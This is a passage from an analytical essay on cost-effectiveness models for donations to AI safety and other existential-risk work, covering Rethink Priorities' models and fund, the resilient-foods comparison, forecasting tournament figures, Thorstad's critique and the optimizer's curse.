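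The threshold is easy to check by hand. A reduction of 1.5 basis points for 8 billion people over 150 years saves 180 million life-years, or 180 per $1,000 at a cost of $1 billion. Over 1,000 years, a quarter of a basis point would be enough, if humanity would otherwise survive that long.

The second and third projects have almost the same expected value, but only one appeals to a donor who is slightly averse to making no difference or doing harm. The fourth removes more than four times as much risk on average as either of them, but its chance of harm still makes it unattractive to that donor. Reducing the chance of harm can matter more to such a donor than finding a project with a larger effect.

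The report's assumptions favored existential-risk work in one respect. They capped a backfire at the size of a success and made every project positive on average, so none of the twelve projects could reach the break-even point of 2.33.

### Objections and replies

The defaults drew the most criticism. A reader asked Rethink Priorities why the megaproject was more likely to fail than the small project, when a larger budget should raise the chances of both success and harm. The team agreed with the reasoning but defended the megaproject's low chance of any effect, arguing that money may not solve alignment if the problem is very hard and may not be needed if it is easy. Between those extremes, it said, someone would still have to persuade companies and governments to adopt the solution. It conceded that a few billion dollars would probably change something, so a higher chance of some effect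 and a lower chance of a good one might be more realistic. Under the formula above, lowering the chance of a good effect would bring the project closer to doing net harm.

Another reader noticed that preventing natural disasters scored about as well as the AI projects, and concluded that the defaults deserved very little trust. Rethink Priorities agreed; it had planned to offer authoritative numbers but couldn't reach a consensus. But it saw nothing obviously wrong with the disaster result, because much of the benefit over 1,000 years came from preventing smaller catastrophes. A third critic predicted that many users would leave the defaults unchanged, which Rethink Priorities called a fair criticism.

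Other objections concern the structure:

- The simulation assumes that a project changes the risk for a few decades at most. Someone who expects safety research to produce a superintelligent system that protects people permanently has to imitate this by setting later risks very low.
- It counts extinction and smaller disasters but leaves out futures as bad as extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship.
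- It ignores later side effects. The team acknowledged that a pause in AI development, for instance, could lower the risk now and raise it afterwards.
- It follows existential-risk projects for 1,000 years but takes the value of cash transfers from existing estimates, without following their effects on economic growth.

The last of these skews the comparison between causes. The team answered that long-run side effects would add so much noise that the choice of which ones to include might determine the result. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which introduces the research series, says that people with little confidence in any one scenario for the future can't have much confidence in any one estimate of what reducing existential risk is worth.

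### From a tool for exploring to a fund

Rethink Priorities planned to use the model to assess its own research projects. When asked later who else was using it, Shiller said some organisations had looked closely at it but that he couldn't give details.

On 20 May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) announced the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among existing funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities uses a newer model to set the split. In 2023 the team told users to distrust its default inputs, but it now publishes a set of defaults and allocates donations according to them. In its *Frequently asked questions*, Rethink Priorities defends explicit modelling on the grounds that choosing causes by their broad features is likely to mislead.

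The new model no longer reduces each option to one average. For each fund, Rethink Priorities estimates the impact in six periods, from the next 5 years to more than 500 years away, under eight attitudes to risk. It then scores the fund from the standpoint of 14 worldviews, each with its own moral weights for animals, attitude to risk and concern for the future. A worldview's score for a fund is the sum, over the six periods, of

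impact in the period × weight given to the period.

The final split is a weighted average of nine methods for settling disagreements between the worldviews.

Funds for catastrophic risks get very large scores under any worldview that puts a weight meaningfully above zero on the period beyond 500 years, so the distant future can still outweigh everything else. The team limits this by including five worldviews, which together have 30% of the total weight, that place no value on anything more than a century away. However, under a highly risk-averse worldview that gives the far future a weight of just 1%, a fund that could raise existential risk may get no support because the possible loss is so large.

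Some important inputs are guesses. The team assumes that existential risk is unusually high now and will fall if humanity gets through the present period. They say this may be wrong, and that they adopted it partly because many people in the field believe it and partly because it makes calculations about the far future easier.

It also cuts the estimated impact of all work outside AI by 40%, because AI might make that work pointless. The 40% came from informally asking several people, some of them at AI companies. A commenter who doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare thought the cut might need to be larger. According to Rethink Priorities, raising it to 90% would give AI safety little extra money and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the cut also applies to biorisk and nuclear work. The split depends more on attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and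 the method of combining worldviews.

The results therefore depend heavily on who chooses the worldviews. One commenter used an AI model to classify the past work of Rethink Priorities' research team, and objected that half its members had been strong advocates for animal welfare while none seemed to specialise in global health. Their backgrounds don't show that the weights are wrong, and donors who disagree with the weights can change them using a companion tool called Donor Compass.

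The fund's first round allocated more than $700,000, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross Cause Fund our first distribution round*. The team had calculated the recommended split for a budget of $200 million, nearly 300 times as much. Diminishing returns are one reason to spread money across several funds, but they matter much less at the smaller amount.

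## Comparing AI safety with another project in one simulation

A donor choosing between two projects only needs to know which does more good per dollar. That comparison can be more certain than the estimate for either project, because dividing one estimate by the other cancels any uncertainty that affects both equally.

Suppose the estimates for projects A and B both depend on how much an extra safety researcher lowers existential risk, and the uncertainty about that factor has a standard deviation of one power of ten. Each estimate also has its own separate error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 powers of ten, and A's median is twice B's. Each project's 90% interval then spans a factor of about 2,300, but A beats B in about 86% of draws because each draw uses the same value of the shared factor for both projects.

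To see why, take logarithms. The variance of the ratio is

σ² = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB,

where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. The shared factor drops out, which leaves the two small errors and a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. A's twofold lead is 0.30 on this scale, just over one standard deviation, and a normal distribution puts 86% of draws above that point. If the simulation draws the large factor separately for each project, the standard deviation rises to 1.44 and A's lead hardly shows.

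| How the large factor enters | 90% range of A ÷ B | Chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| Same value for both projects | 0.7 to 5.8 | 86% |
| Drawn separately for each | 0.008 to 470 | 58% |
| Raises one and lowers the other | 0.001 to 4,200 | 56% |

The last row is easy to overlook. A common cause only helps the comparison if it moves both projects in the same direction.

### Resilient foods against AI safety

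*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compared safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) with preparing to produce foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms. AGI here means AI that can do every human task at least as well as people can. The authors chose AGI safety as the yardstick because people who work on existential risk already treat it as a top priority, so a project that beat it might deserve to rank first.

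Their Monte Carlo model has one half for each project. Both halves measure the benefit as a percentage of humanity's long-term potential, so the size of the future, which dominated Rethink Priorities' results, cancels out. The authors sample everything else separately for each project.

The AI half of the comparison comes from the Oxford Prioritisation Project's model of donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. It also uses earlier work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Denkenberger and colleagues updated several of the inputs.

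| Input to the AI half | 90% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Total existential risk over 100 years | 2.3% to 38% | 16% |
| Share of that risk due to AI | 6.4% to 58% | 26% |
| AI risk, estimated directly | 0.8% to 20% | 8% |
| Safety researchers by the time risky AGI exists | 90 to 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of bad outcomes that doubling all safety work would avert | 0.1% to 10% | 3% |
| Researchers eventually gained by adding one now | 0.75 to 5 | 2.3 |
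| Cost of a researcher's whole career | $3 million to $10 million | $6 million |

The means give a rough answer by hand.

1. Multiply total risk by AI's share, then average the result with the direct estimate, giving the first method two-thirds of the weight. AI risk comes to about 5.4%.
2. Divide the 3% by 500 researchers and multiply by 1.4, because the first extra researchers achieve more than the average one. Each averts 0.0084% of the bad outcomes.
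3. Multiply by 2.3 for the people each newcomer brings in. That makes 0.019%.
4. Multiply by the 5.4% risk. One added researcher removes about 0.1 basis points.
5. Divide into $6 million. The cost is about $58 million per basis point.

The published 90% range for AI safety converts to $10 million to $5 billion per basis point. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about $220 million, which is within Linch Zhang's range of acceptable prices.

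The food half of the simulation multiplies the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the number of years preparation stays useful, the share of humanity's potential the catastrophe would destroy, and the share of that loss preparation would prevent. It then divides the result by the cost. It covers full-scale nuclear war between Russia and the United States as well as smaller shocks that cut harvests by about 10%. One version takes several inputs from a survey of researchers, and the other uses inputs from Anders Sandberg, a co-author.

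| Mean inputs for nuclear war | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years for which preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Loss of humanity's potential | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |

The two versions give similar results because their differences roughly cancel, so the similarity doesn't confirm either one. Sandberg's expected loss is six times smaller, but his longer horizon and lower cost together make the project about seven and a half times more cost-effective. The differences don't cancel for the smaller shocks, where the survey's mean loss is 13% and Sandberg's is 0.03%.

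### How often the foods win

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey: ratio of means | Survey: chance that foods win | Sandberg: ratio of means | Sandberg: chance that foods win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |
| Average over the programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |

The ratios compare foods with AI safety after about $3 billion of spending, which is what 500 careers at $6 million each would cost.

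These probabilities are high because the medians are far apart, even though the ratio is very uncertain. In the survey version, the published range spans a factor of 1,000 for foods and 500 for AI safety. If both estimates are log-normal and independent, their ratio spans a factor of about 11,000. But the midpoint for foods is about 140 times the midpoint for AI safety, so foods are usually more cost-effective.

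Sandberg's version gives higher probabilities that foods are more cost-effective than AI safety, but lower ratios of mean cost-effectiveness, because his ranges are narrower. A donor who wants to do the most expected good needs the ratio of means, which can't be calculated from the probability alone.

The ratios of means look fragile. Sandberg's average ratio is only 10, which requires the mean for AI safety to lie above the top of its own 90% range. The cause may be the headcount, which has a normal distribution. Some draws therefore fall close to zero, and dividing by them inflates the mean, as it did in NunoSempere's model. Denkenberger (2018), in *Cost-effectiveness of foods for global catastrophes*, had already found that better-behaved distributions in the AI half doubled AI safety's cost-effectiveness. The 2022 paper treats the probabilities as more robust than the ratios.

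The authors tested their result by moving food inputs to the unfavourable ends of their ranges until AI safety came out ahead for the next dollar. This took three changes in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. They didn't run the same test on the AI inputs, and both versions use the same AI model, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake in it. Assuming 90 researchers instead of 500, and that doubling the work averts 10% of bad outcomes instead of 3%, makes AI safety about 18 times as cost-effective. Those two changes would put AI safety ahead in both versions for the 100-millionth dollar.

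### The authors' ties and the outside critics

Three of the four authors were associated with ALLFED, which works on these foods and stood to gain from the conclusion. They disclosed this and pointed out that two of the four had also published on AGI safety. ALLFED sent the survey to 32 researchers and got eight replies, two of them from authors. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that four respondents were affiliated with ALLFED and would probably overestimate both the damage from nuclear war and the benefit of the foods. The questions were also biased toward high estimates, since they asked how much war would reduce humanity's potential and what percentage of the harm the foods would prevent.

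In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), NunoSempere ran an earlier version of the simulation with his own inputs. The chance that the next dollar would do more good if spent on resilient foods than on AI safety fell from 95% to about 50%. He disagreed strongly with the original inputs on the risk of cost overruns and on how much ALLFED's work would help in a catastrophe. For a $100 million programme he got 15%, though he thought the true figure was probably higher. He still found 50% encouraging, and considered the case for an organisation in this area relatively solid.

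The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, later posted three evaluations of the paper and the authors' reply. The harshest was *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"* by Alex Bates (2023), an analyst with ten years of experience in cost-effectiveness work. Bates called Sandberg's version effectively another survey "with an n of 1". He thought it absurd on its face that about $86 million could prevent some 40% of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war. The authors replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs, and agreed that the cost estimate was probably too low.

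Bates's main complaint was that the paper compares foods with AI safety instead of with doing nothing. A mediocre case for foods would look excellent beside a poor enough case for AI safety, and if both projects did harm, the less harmful one would still rank higher. Denkenberger and colleagues had left harm out because it could affect either project and they saw no obvious reason to expect more from one than the other. That argument may be enough to rank the two projects, but it doesn't show that funding either is better than funding neither.

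The authors answered that they would have used Open Philanthropy's figure for its last dollar, equivalent to $20 billion per basis point, had it been available. They estimated that foods were about 10,000 times more cost-effective than that. This comparison with an outside figure is more useful to a donor than the ratio to AI safety because it doesn't depend on the simulation's AI estimate, but all the doubts about the food estimate remain.

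Scott Janzwood, a political scientist and a friend of Sandberg's, was less troubled by the authors' ties. He argued that few people would analyse such a subject so deeply unless they already worked on it. That is a fair reason for them to write the paper, but eight replies, half of them from one organisation, are still not a good sample of expert opinion. Bates concluded that moving money from AI safety to foods based on this paper alone would be premature. The authors said they wanted more money for foods but had never meant to argue for taking it from AI safety.

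### Aligning AI to animal welfare

*Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Dickens, 2026) is closer to the example of a shared factor. It compares work on making an aligned AI good for animals with work on general alignment, which Dickens defines as getting a superintelligent AI to pursue any goal without killing everyone. He wrote an outline, had an AI tool turn it into Squiggle code, corrected the code and chose every input himself.

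Dickens's central assumption is that the value of marginal spending is inversely proportional to the cost of solving the problem. If general alignment costs C dollars to solve, one dollar buys 1/C of a solution. If the animal problem costs k times less, one dollar buys k/C of its solution, which is k times as much whatever the value of C. Dickens thinks C could be anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion, but this thousandfold range has no direct effect on the comparison.

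His other inputs are:

- cost advantage of the animal problem (k): 3 to 30
- further spending that a dollar of animal work attracts, as a multiplier: 1 to 10
- chance that people solve general alignment: 12%
- chance that aligned AI is good for animals without special effort: 70%
- harm to animals if it isn't, relative to the benefit if it is: 0.01 to 0.1

The 12% comes from a separate calculation of how often total spending exceeds C, so the cost still affects the result through that figure. Dickens applies no spending multiplier to general alignment because he considers the field already well enough known.

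Animal work only pays off if people solve general alignment and the result would otherwise be bad for animals. The comparison of progress per dollar is therefore

k × multiplier × 12% × 30%.

If both ranges are log-normal, their means are about 12.1 and 4.0, so the result is about 1.76. Dickens's published mean is 1.7 in favour of animal work, with a 90% range of 0.22 to 5.1. But the median works out at only about 1.08, and animal work comes out ahead in roughly 53% of draws. Its expected advantage comes from the minority of draws in which the problem is very cheap to solve and early spending attracts a lot more spending.

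Progress on the two problems isn't equally valuable, so Dickens also compares how much each dollar helps animals. General alignment helps them too if aligned AI turns out well for them by default. On this measure, animal work is 2.7 times better, with a range of 0.34 to 7.9. The figure excludes alignment's effects on people. Dickens notes that the result easily reverses, since general alignment is 1.5 times as good for animals with no spending multiplier.

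The range is narrow for this field. Its ends differ by a factor of about 23, compared with 690 in NunoSempere's estimate of dollars per basis point. This is partly because Dickens entered the 12% and the 70% as single numbers, although people disagree about both. *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* questions whether aligned AI would be good for animals without specific efforts to ensure this, partly because current methods may lock in the values that developers give it. Lowering the 70% to 50% raises the advantage of animal work from 2.7 to about 6.

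The last input, the size of the bad outcome for animals relative to the good one, could distort the comparison more. Dickens assumes that the bad outcome is much smaller, but says that someone who expects wild-animal suffering to spread across the universe could reasonably enter 100 or more. The odds of a good outcome are 70 to 30, as they were for Rethink Priorities' AI projects, so the break-even point is again 2.33. Near that value, the ratio can be arbitrarily large because its denominator is close to zero. Above it, general alignment harms animals on average, and the ratio turns negative and no longer ranks the two kinds of work. This kind of ratio doesn't weigh the harm to animals against the benefit to people, so the two have to be compared directly.

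Dickens prefers a third option, campaigning for a pause in AI development, which he already thought was better than marginal alignment research. He reasons that because animal work isn't clearly better than alignment research, the campaign is probably better than animal work too. This follows only if the campaign's advantage over alignment research is larger than any advantage animal work has over it. His model doesn't include an estimate for the campaign, so the size of the campaign's advantage is a matter of judgement.

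### When the shared structure is wrong

Modelling a factor as common to two projects makes the comparison between them firmer only if the same factor really does affect both. In the example at the start, A has an 86% chance of beating B if the factor is shared and a 58% chance if it isn't, so a modeller who thinks the two cases equally likely should put the chance at 72%.

Denkenberger and colleagues model a food catastrophe and an AI catastrophe in two separate universes, but admit that both belong in the same one. A nuclear war could stop anyone from building AGI. An early arrival of AGI would make food preparations obsolete, either by destroying humanity or by providing far better technology. It would also leave fewer years in which to recruit safety researchers, so each researcher would count for more under the paper's formula. Changing the date of AGI therefore moves the two estimates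 in opposite directions, as in the third row of the example. If AGI arrived within ten years, Sandberg's 75-year horizon would shrink by a factor of at least 7.5, which is almost enough on its own to cancel the tenfold average lead he gives food preparations.

The authors also assume logarithmic returns, and no range covers the uncertainty in that assumption. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the money already spent. They put past spending on resilient foods at under $1 million, so the next dollar is worth about a hundred times as much as the 100-millionth. That accounts for most of the rise in the survey version's ratio from 6 to 400. Bates argued that a food is useless until somebody has invented it, in which case spending achieves nothing until the dollar that completes the work. The authors replied that early research is cheap and raises the chance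 of success. They may be right, and the 98% depends on it.

Dickens's assumption has the same weakness. It treats half a solution to either problem as half as good as a whole one. If only a complete solution to the animal problem would help any animals, a small early grant may be worth much less than k implies.

Denkenberger and colleagues say that this sort of uncertainty is larger than the uncertainty in their inputs and significantly reduces their overall confidence, though they don't say by how much. ALLFED's website nevertheless summarises their paper as showing that foods are more cost-effective "with a confidence of at least 84%". A reader who gives the model a 50% chance of being sound, and who would be 50% confident in the conclusion if it weren't, would be 67% confident overall.

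## Why the estimates differ so widely and the highest is usually too high

The models of AI safety work produce estimates in different units, so readers can't rank the estimates directly. They can still compare how much each estimate changes when its most influential input changes, and what evidence supports that input.

| Model | Unit | Input that moves the result most | Size of the movement | Evidence for the input |
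|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | QARYs per $1 million | Relevance of the research topic | 1,000-fold between two plausible views | The authors' judgement |
| Arb Research on AI Safety Camp | Dollars per new researcher | Share of participants who change career | 6-fold, from 1.6% to 10% | 101 career records and 24 survey replies |
| Abramovitch and Chen | Quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar | Weights for audience and message | 120-fold across ten channels | A rater's judgement and about 50 conversations |
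| NunoSempere | Dollars per basis point | Existential risk removed so far | 200-fold | One person's sense of what would be too high |
| Rethink Priorities | Healthy life-years per $1,000 | How long humanity expands through space | 16-fold for each doubling | An assumption that users can change |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | Resilient foods relative to AI safety | Share of bad outcomes averted by doubling safety work | 100-fold | Judgement, partly taken from earlier models |
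| Dickens | Animal-focused alignment relative to general alignment | Harm to animals if aligned AI turns out badly for them | Can reverse the sign | Judgement |

The smallest change comes from the only input that somebody counted. That model also estimates only new researchers gained, so a donor who wants to know about existential risk has to add inputs based on judgment. Michael Dickens makes the general point in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that a modeller has to make up numbers that readers will dispute, and that changing them changes the result radically. He still thinks people should do more of this modelling.

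Cost estimates can also be wrong. Dickens compared conventional animal advocacy with AnimalHarmBench, a benchmark meant to improve how AI systems treat animals. Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the benchmark cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed.

### How likely the catastrophe is

The group that became the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, with results published in 2023. More than 200 people made forecasts over four months. Some were superforecasters, who have strong records on ordinary forecasting questions, and others were specialists in the risks being forecast. The table shows their estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000.

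| By | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The groups are furthest apart on the nearest date, so much of the disagreement seems to be about how soon AI could become that dangerous. Both sets of forecasts are four years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

In Denkenberger and colleagues' model, extra safety work averts a fixed share of the AI risk, so averting a basis point costs more when the risk is lower. With their mean inputs and an AI risk of 5.4%, the cost is about $58 million per basis point. It rises to about $100 million with the experts' risk estimate of 3%, and to about $820 million with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

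NunoSempere's model has no input for the level of risk, but the forecasts are still useful for checking its upper limit, which is that the AI safety community has already removed 2 percentage points of risk. If 0.38% remains, the community has removed 84% of the original risk, which is hard to believe. If 3% remains, it has removed 40%.

Some of the best-known higher figures are for different events. The philosopher Toby Ord's one in six covers existential catastrophe from every cause by 2100, and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% is for the collapse of civilisation. The tournament's own figures rise to 2.1% and 12% when the event is AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Two modellers can disagree by a factor of five or more without noticing that they have different events in mind.

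### What the money changes

Even people who agree about the risk have no measurement of its tractability, meaning how much extra work reduces it. Denkenberger and colleagues ask what doubling all future safety work would achieve, while NunoSempere asks what past work has achieved, yet rough central figures from the two models nearly coincide at about $58 million per basis point. The match is probably luck and is weak evidence for the figure, because the inputs are guesses by people who read much the same literature, each with a range spanning a factor of 100 or more.

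The estimates also depend on a guess about replaceability, the share p of a programme's results that would have happened anyway. The cost of each additional result is 1/(1 − p) times the apparent cost.

| Share that would have happened anyway | Cost multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 98% | 50 |

A survey of participants might distinguish 50% from 95%, but it could hardly distinguish 95% from 98%, even though that difference makes the programme two and a half times as expensive. Programmes that select people who are already keen on AI safety are the most likely to be near the bottom of this table.

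The donor's money is replaceable as well. If a large grantmaker would have paid for the same project, a gift mostly frees that grantmaker's money, so its effect depends on what the grantmaker funds next. Few of these models include this effect.

### What survival is worth

Models that measure benefits in lives or life-years also need a value for the future. The usual argument is that extinction would eliminate trillions of future lives, so a high risk of it makes prevention enormously valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk can instead make prevention less valuable.

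He begins with a model of Ord's. Suppose every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v/r. Multiplying the two gives

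f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving the risk is worth half a century's value whether the risk was 20% or 2%, because a higher risk makes the work more urgent but also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel. If the work instead removes a fixed number of basis points, the benefit is proportional to the value of a century divided by the risk, so removing one basis point is worth a hundredth as much at 20% as at 0.2%.

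The estimate depends even more on later risk if each century is more valuable than the last. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of this century when risk stays at 20% per century, and about 50,000 times when it stays at 0.2%.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies the argument to a biosecurity estimate published by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1% in relative terms, and assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of 10 billion. In their most pessimistic version, the biological risk is 0.5% to 2% per century.

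| Total risk per century | Centuries in which the spending helps | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | All | $0.125 to $0.50 |
| 20% | All | $50 to $200 |
| 20% | This one | $250 to $1,000 |
| 1% | This one | $50 |

The first row follows from the formula; Thorstad's table gives $5 as the upper figure there, which appears to be a mistake. The last row uses only the 0.5% biological risk, because a 2% biological risk can't be part of a 1% total risk. The cost rises 2,000-fold between the first row and the third because the life-years at stake fall from 10 quadrillion to 5 trillion. GiveWell's best global health charities save a life-year for roughly $100, so the project goes from far more cost-effective than those charities to less cost-effective.

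Much of that reversal comes from the price. Spending $250 billion to remove 0.5 to 2 basis points costs $125 billion to $500 billion per basis point, more than a hundred times the $1 billion at the top of the range Linch Zhang thought acceptable. At $1 billion per basis point, the same 20% background risk gives a cost of about $2 per life-year. Thorstad's argument removes the astronomical returns, but AI safety work would still be more cost-effective than malaria nets if anyone could actually buy basis points at that price.

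The standard reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", when new technologies make extinction unusually likely, and may become much safer if it survives. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk in that case, assuming a 20% risk per century while the danger lasts.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
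|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Reducing extinction risk has large value only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad doubts both. He expects that today's worrying technologies will probably give way to more powerful ones, and he thinks the case that humanity will grow wiser lacks detail. Even uniting the world under one government would help less than it might seem. Some countries already hold more than 5% of the world's population, so unity could raise those countries' stake in preventing extinction by at most a factor of twenty.

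But even a donor who gives the bottom-left cell only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20%, should value the cut at about 1.7 centuries, or 17 times its value under constant risk. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that matters most here, that advanced AI could end the time of perils by managing the other risks. If that's right, making AI safe also removes much of the background risk.

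All this affects how AI safety compares with global health, but it largely cancels out between two AI safety projects.

### Estimates that go out of date

Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving and used to work at GiveWell, pointed out in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that each estimate is less useful when the field is changing. A line of research such as interpretability can come into fashion and go out again within a few years. An organisation built to work with one political party may lose most of its expected value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on evidence that accumulates slowly, such as a study Zabel cites that took about eight years from start to publication.

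Some of these inputs are out of date. NunoSempere's median inputs put the AI safety community's entire past cost at about $813 million, less than Coefficient Giving alone expects to direct to AI grants in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's relevance weights are also dated, since they reflect how important each research topic looked in 2023.

### The optimizer's curse

Disagreement alone would make some estimates too high and others too low, but donors look for the highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows why the option with the highest estimate tends to fall short of it, even when every estimate is unbiased.

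Suppose that ten projects are equally good and an analyst estimates each one separately. The errors are as likely to be high as low and have a standard deviation of one power of ten, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. The highest estimate will nearly always have a large positive error. That error averages 1.54 standard deviations, or a factor of about 35 (10^1.54) in this example, according to Smith and Winkler's figures, reproduced by Ben-Haim (2019) in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

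| Equally good projects | Average error of the highest, in standard deviations | Overstatement if one standard deviation is a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 times |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 times |
| 10 | 1.54 | 35 times |
| 100 | 2.51 | 320 times |

The result holds even if the projects differ in true value. If A is the project with the highest estimate and B is the one that is truly best, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. So A's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because nobody picked B for its estimate, so A's average error is zero or more.

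Real differences between projects reduce the overstatement, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) said that an error in their simulation had made their figures for the overstatement too low. For three projects, each ten times as good as the next, with errors of one power of ten as before, the original figures implied that the top estimate would be about 1.7 times too high on average. The corrected figure is 3.5 times, and the analyst picks the wrong project 27% of the time.

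Choosing the highest estimate also leads to less overestimation when projects share errors, since shared errors cancel when projects are compared. If ten equal projects share an error of one power of ten and each has a separate error of 0.2 powers of ten, choosing the highest adds a factor of about 2 on average, instead of 35 if the separate errors were one power of ten. This favours ranking projects within one model over collecting the best figure from several models. The shared error could still make all the estimates too high or too low.

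Choosing by intuition instead of explicit estimates doesn't avoid the problem. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) observes that a donor who compares how they feel about several funding opportunities is also choosing among uncertain options. The optimizer's curse is harder to notice in this case because nobody wrote down the estimates that turned out to be wrong.

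### Pulling high estimates back

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, set out a remedy in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). His simplest example is a website that ranked beers by treating each one as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Three five-star reviews then give a beer a score of about 3.97, while a hundred give it 4.88, because the assumed reviews matter less as real ones accumulate.

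For charities, the equivalent of those extra reviews is a prior: what the donor would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow normal distributions, the two combine as

posterior mean = (prior variance × estimate + error variance × prior mean) ÷ (prior variance + error variance).

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Karnofsky noted that the formula also works on the logarithms of estimates, which suits estimates that differ by powers of ten.

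Suppose someone claims that a project is 100 times as good as a typical one. In powers of ten, the estimate is 2 and the prior mean is 0. Suppose also that the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two-thirds of projects are within a factor of three of the typical one, and that the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1.

1. Square the standard deviations. The variances are 0.25 and 1.
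2. Multiply the prior variance by the estimate: 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The other term is zero.
3. Divide by the sum of the variances: 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4.
4. Convert back: 10^0.4 is about 2.5.

The claimed 100-fold advantage has shrunk to 2.5-fold. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Error of 0.5 | Error of 1 | Error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
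| 0.5 | 10 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 40 times | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 76 times | 40 times | 10 times |

Shrinking the estimates narrows the gaps between them, but it can change their ranking only if some have larger errors than others. With the same prior of 0.5, a claimed 10-fold advantage with an error of 0.25 shrinks to about 6, which ranks above the less certain 100-fold claim once both are shrunk.

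A second line of evidence helps much only if its errors are largely independent of the first's. One estimate of a 100-fold advantage, with an error of 1, supports an advantage of about 2.5 times. A second such estimate would raise that to about 4.6 if its errors were independent, but only to 2.7 if the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.8. The agreement at $58 million per basis point is probably closer to the correlated case.

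Karnofsky used the formula mainly to argue against trusting explicit estimates, since he thought donors could rarely fill in its terms properly. Amodei agreed in the comments that it was much harder to use for precise calculation. Karnofsky was also wary of the common shortcut of multiplying an estimate by 10% or 20% to be cautious. That discount looks severe, but its size isn't based on how bad the estimate is.

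### When the prior is also a guess

The obvious weakness is that somebody has to choose the prior. Karnofsky asked whether a deworming charity should start from the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and noted that nobody has those averages. The choice matters even for beer. He recalled that the website's rankings changed dramatically when it reduced the weight it gave to the assumed reviews.

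Statisticians can partly solve this problem by estimating the prior from the options themselves. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used this kind of hierarchical analysis, as did a paper by the blogger a year later. The Center for AI Safety's table of eleven programmes and baselines shows how this would work. On a logarithmic scale, the scores centre on about 420 QARYs per $1 million and have a variance of 1.47, which is the sum of the variance from real differences and the variance from errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, real differences account for the remaining 0.47, about a third of the total. Each score should therefore keep about a third of its distance from the centre. The NeurIPS social, which topped the table at 29,000, would fall to about 1,600.

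But if the errors are only half an order of magnitude, the social estimate falls to about 14,000. We have to judge the size of the errors from other evidence, because the scores show their total spread but not how much of it is error. The centre is no more reliable, because it comes from the same model and any optimism in the model affects it too.

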